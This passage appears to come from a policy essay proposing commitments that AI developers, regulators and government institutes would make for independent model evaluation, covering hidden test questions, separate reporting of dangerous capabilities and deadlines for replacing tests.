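Yu, Engelmann and colleagues recommend stating that a pass does not guarantee safety against untested risks. This is sensible but may not be enough, since many car buyers do not understand even the year stamp on a rating. The evaluator should keep dangerous capabilities out of any overall grade and report them separately, so that a chatbot's politeness cannot offset its ability to help with an attack.

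### What each party would have to promise

A developer would have to give the evaluator its models before release, as well as any models it uses only internally. For capability tests, it would provide a version that does not refuse requests and the best available tools. It would agree not to store or train on hidden questions, to report changes and incidents promptly, and to show the protocol version and expiry date wherever it advertised a result. It would also have to let the evaluator publish unfavourable findings.

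A regulator would have to say in advance which legal duties depend on the results. It should guarantee access to a model if the developer refuses it, and protect good-faith researchers from legal threats. It could require companies to use the current version of a test without writing the questions or pass marks into law, where they would be slow to change. If it used a grade as evidence that a model was safe, it would have to check that the tests covered the model's intended use.

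A government institute could run the tests that involve the most sensitive information. It would need secure storage for hidden questions and enough money to prepare replacement questions in advance. It could share this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has members from ten governments, including the EU. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

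The institute would also have to publish a record of the deadlines it missed. If it took 100 days to replace a test under the 60-day rule, it should say so and mark the results from the extra 40 days as unreliable.
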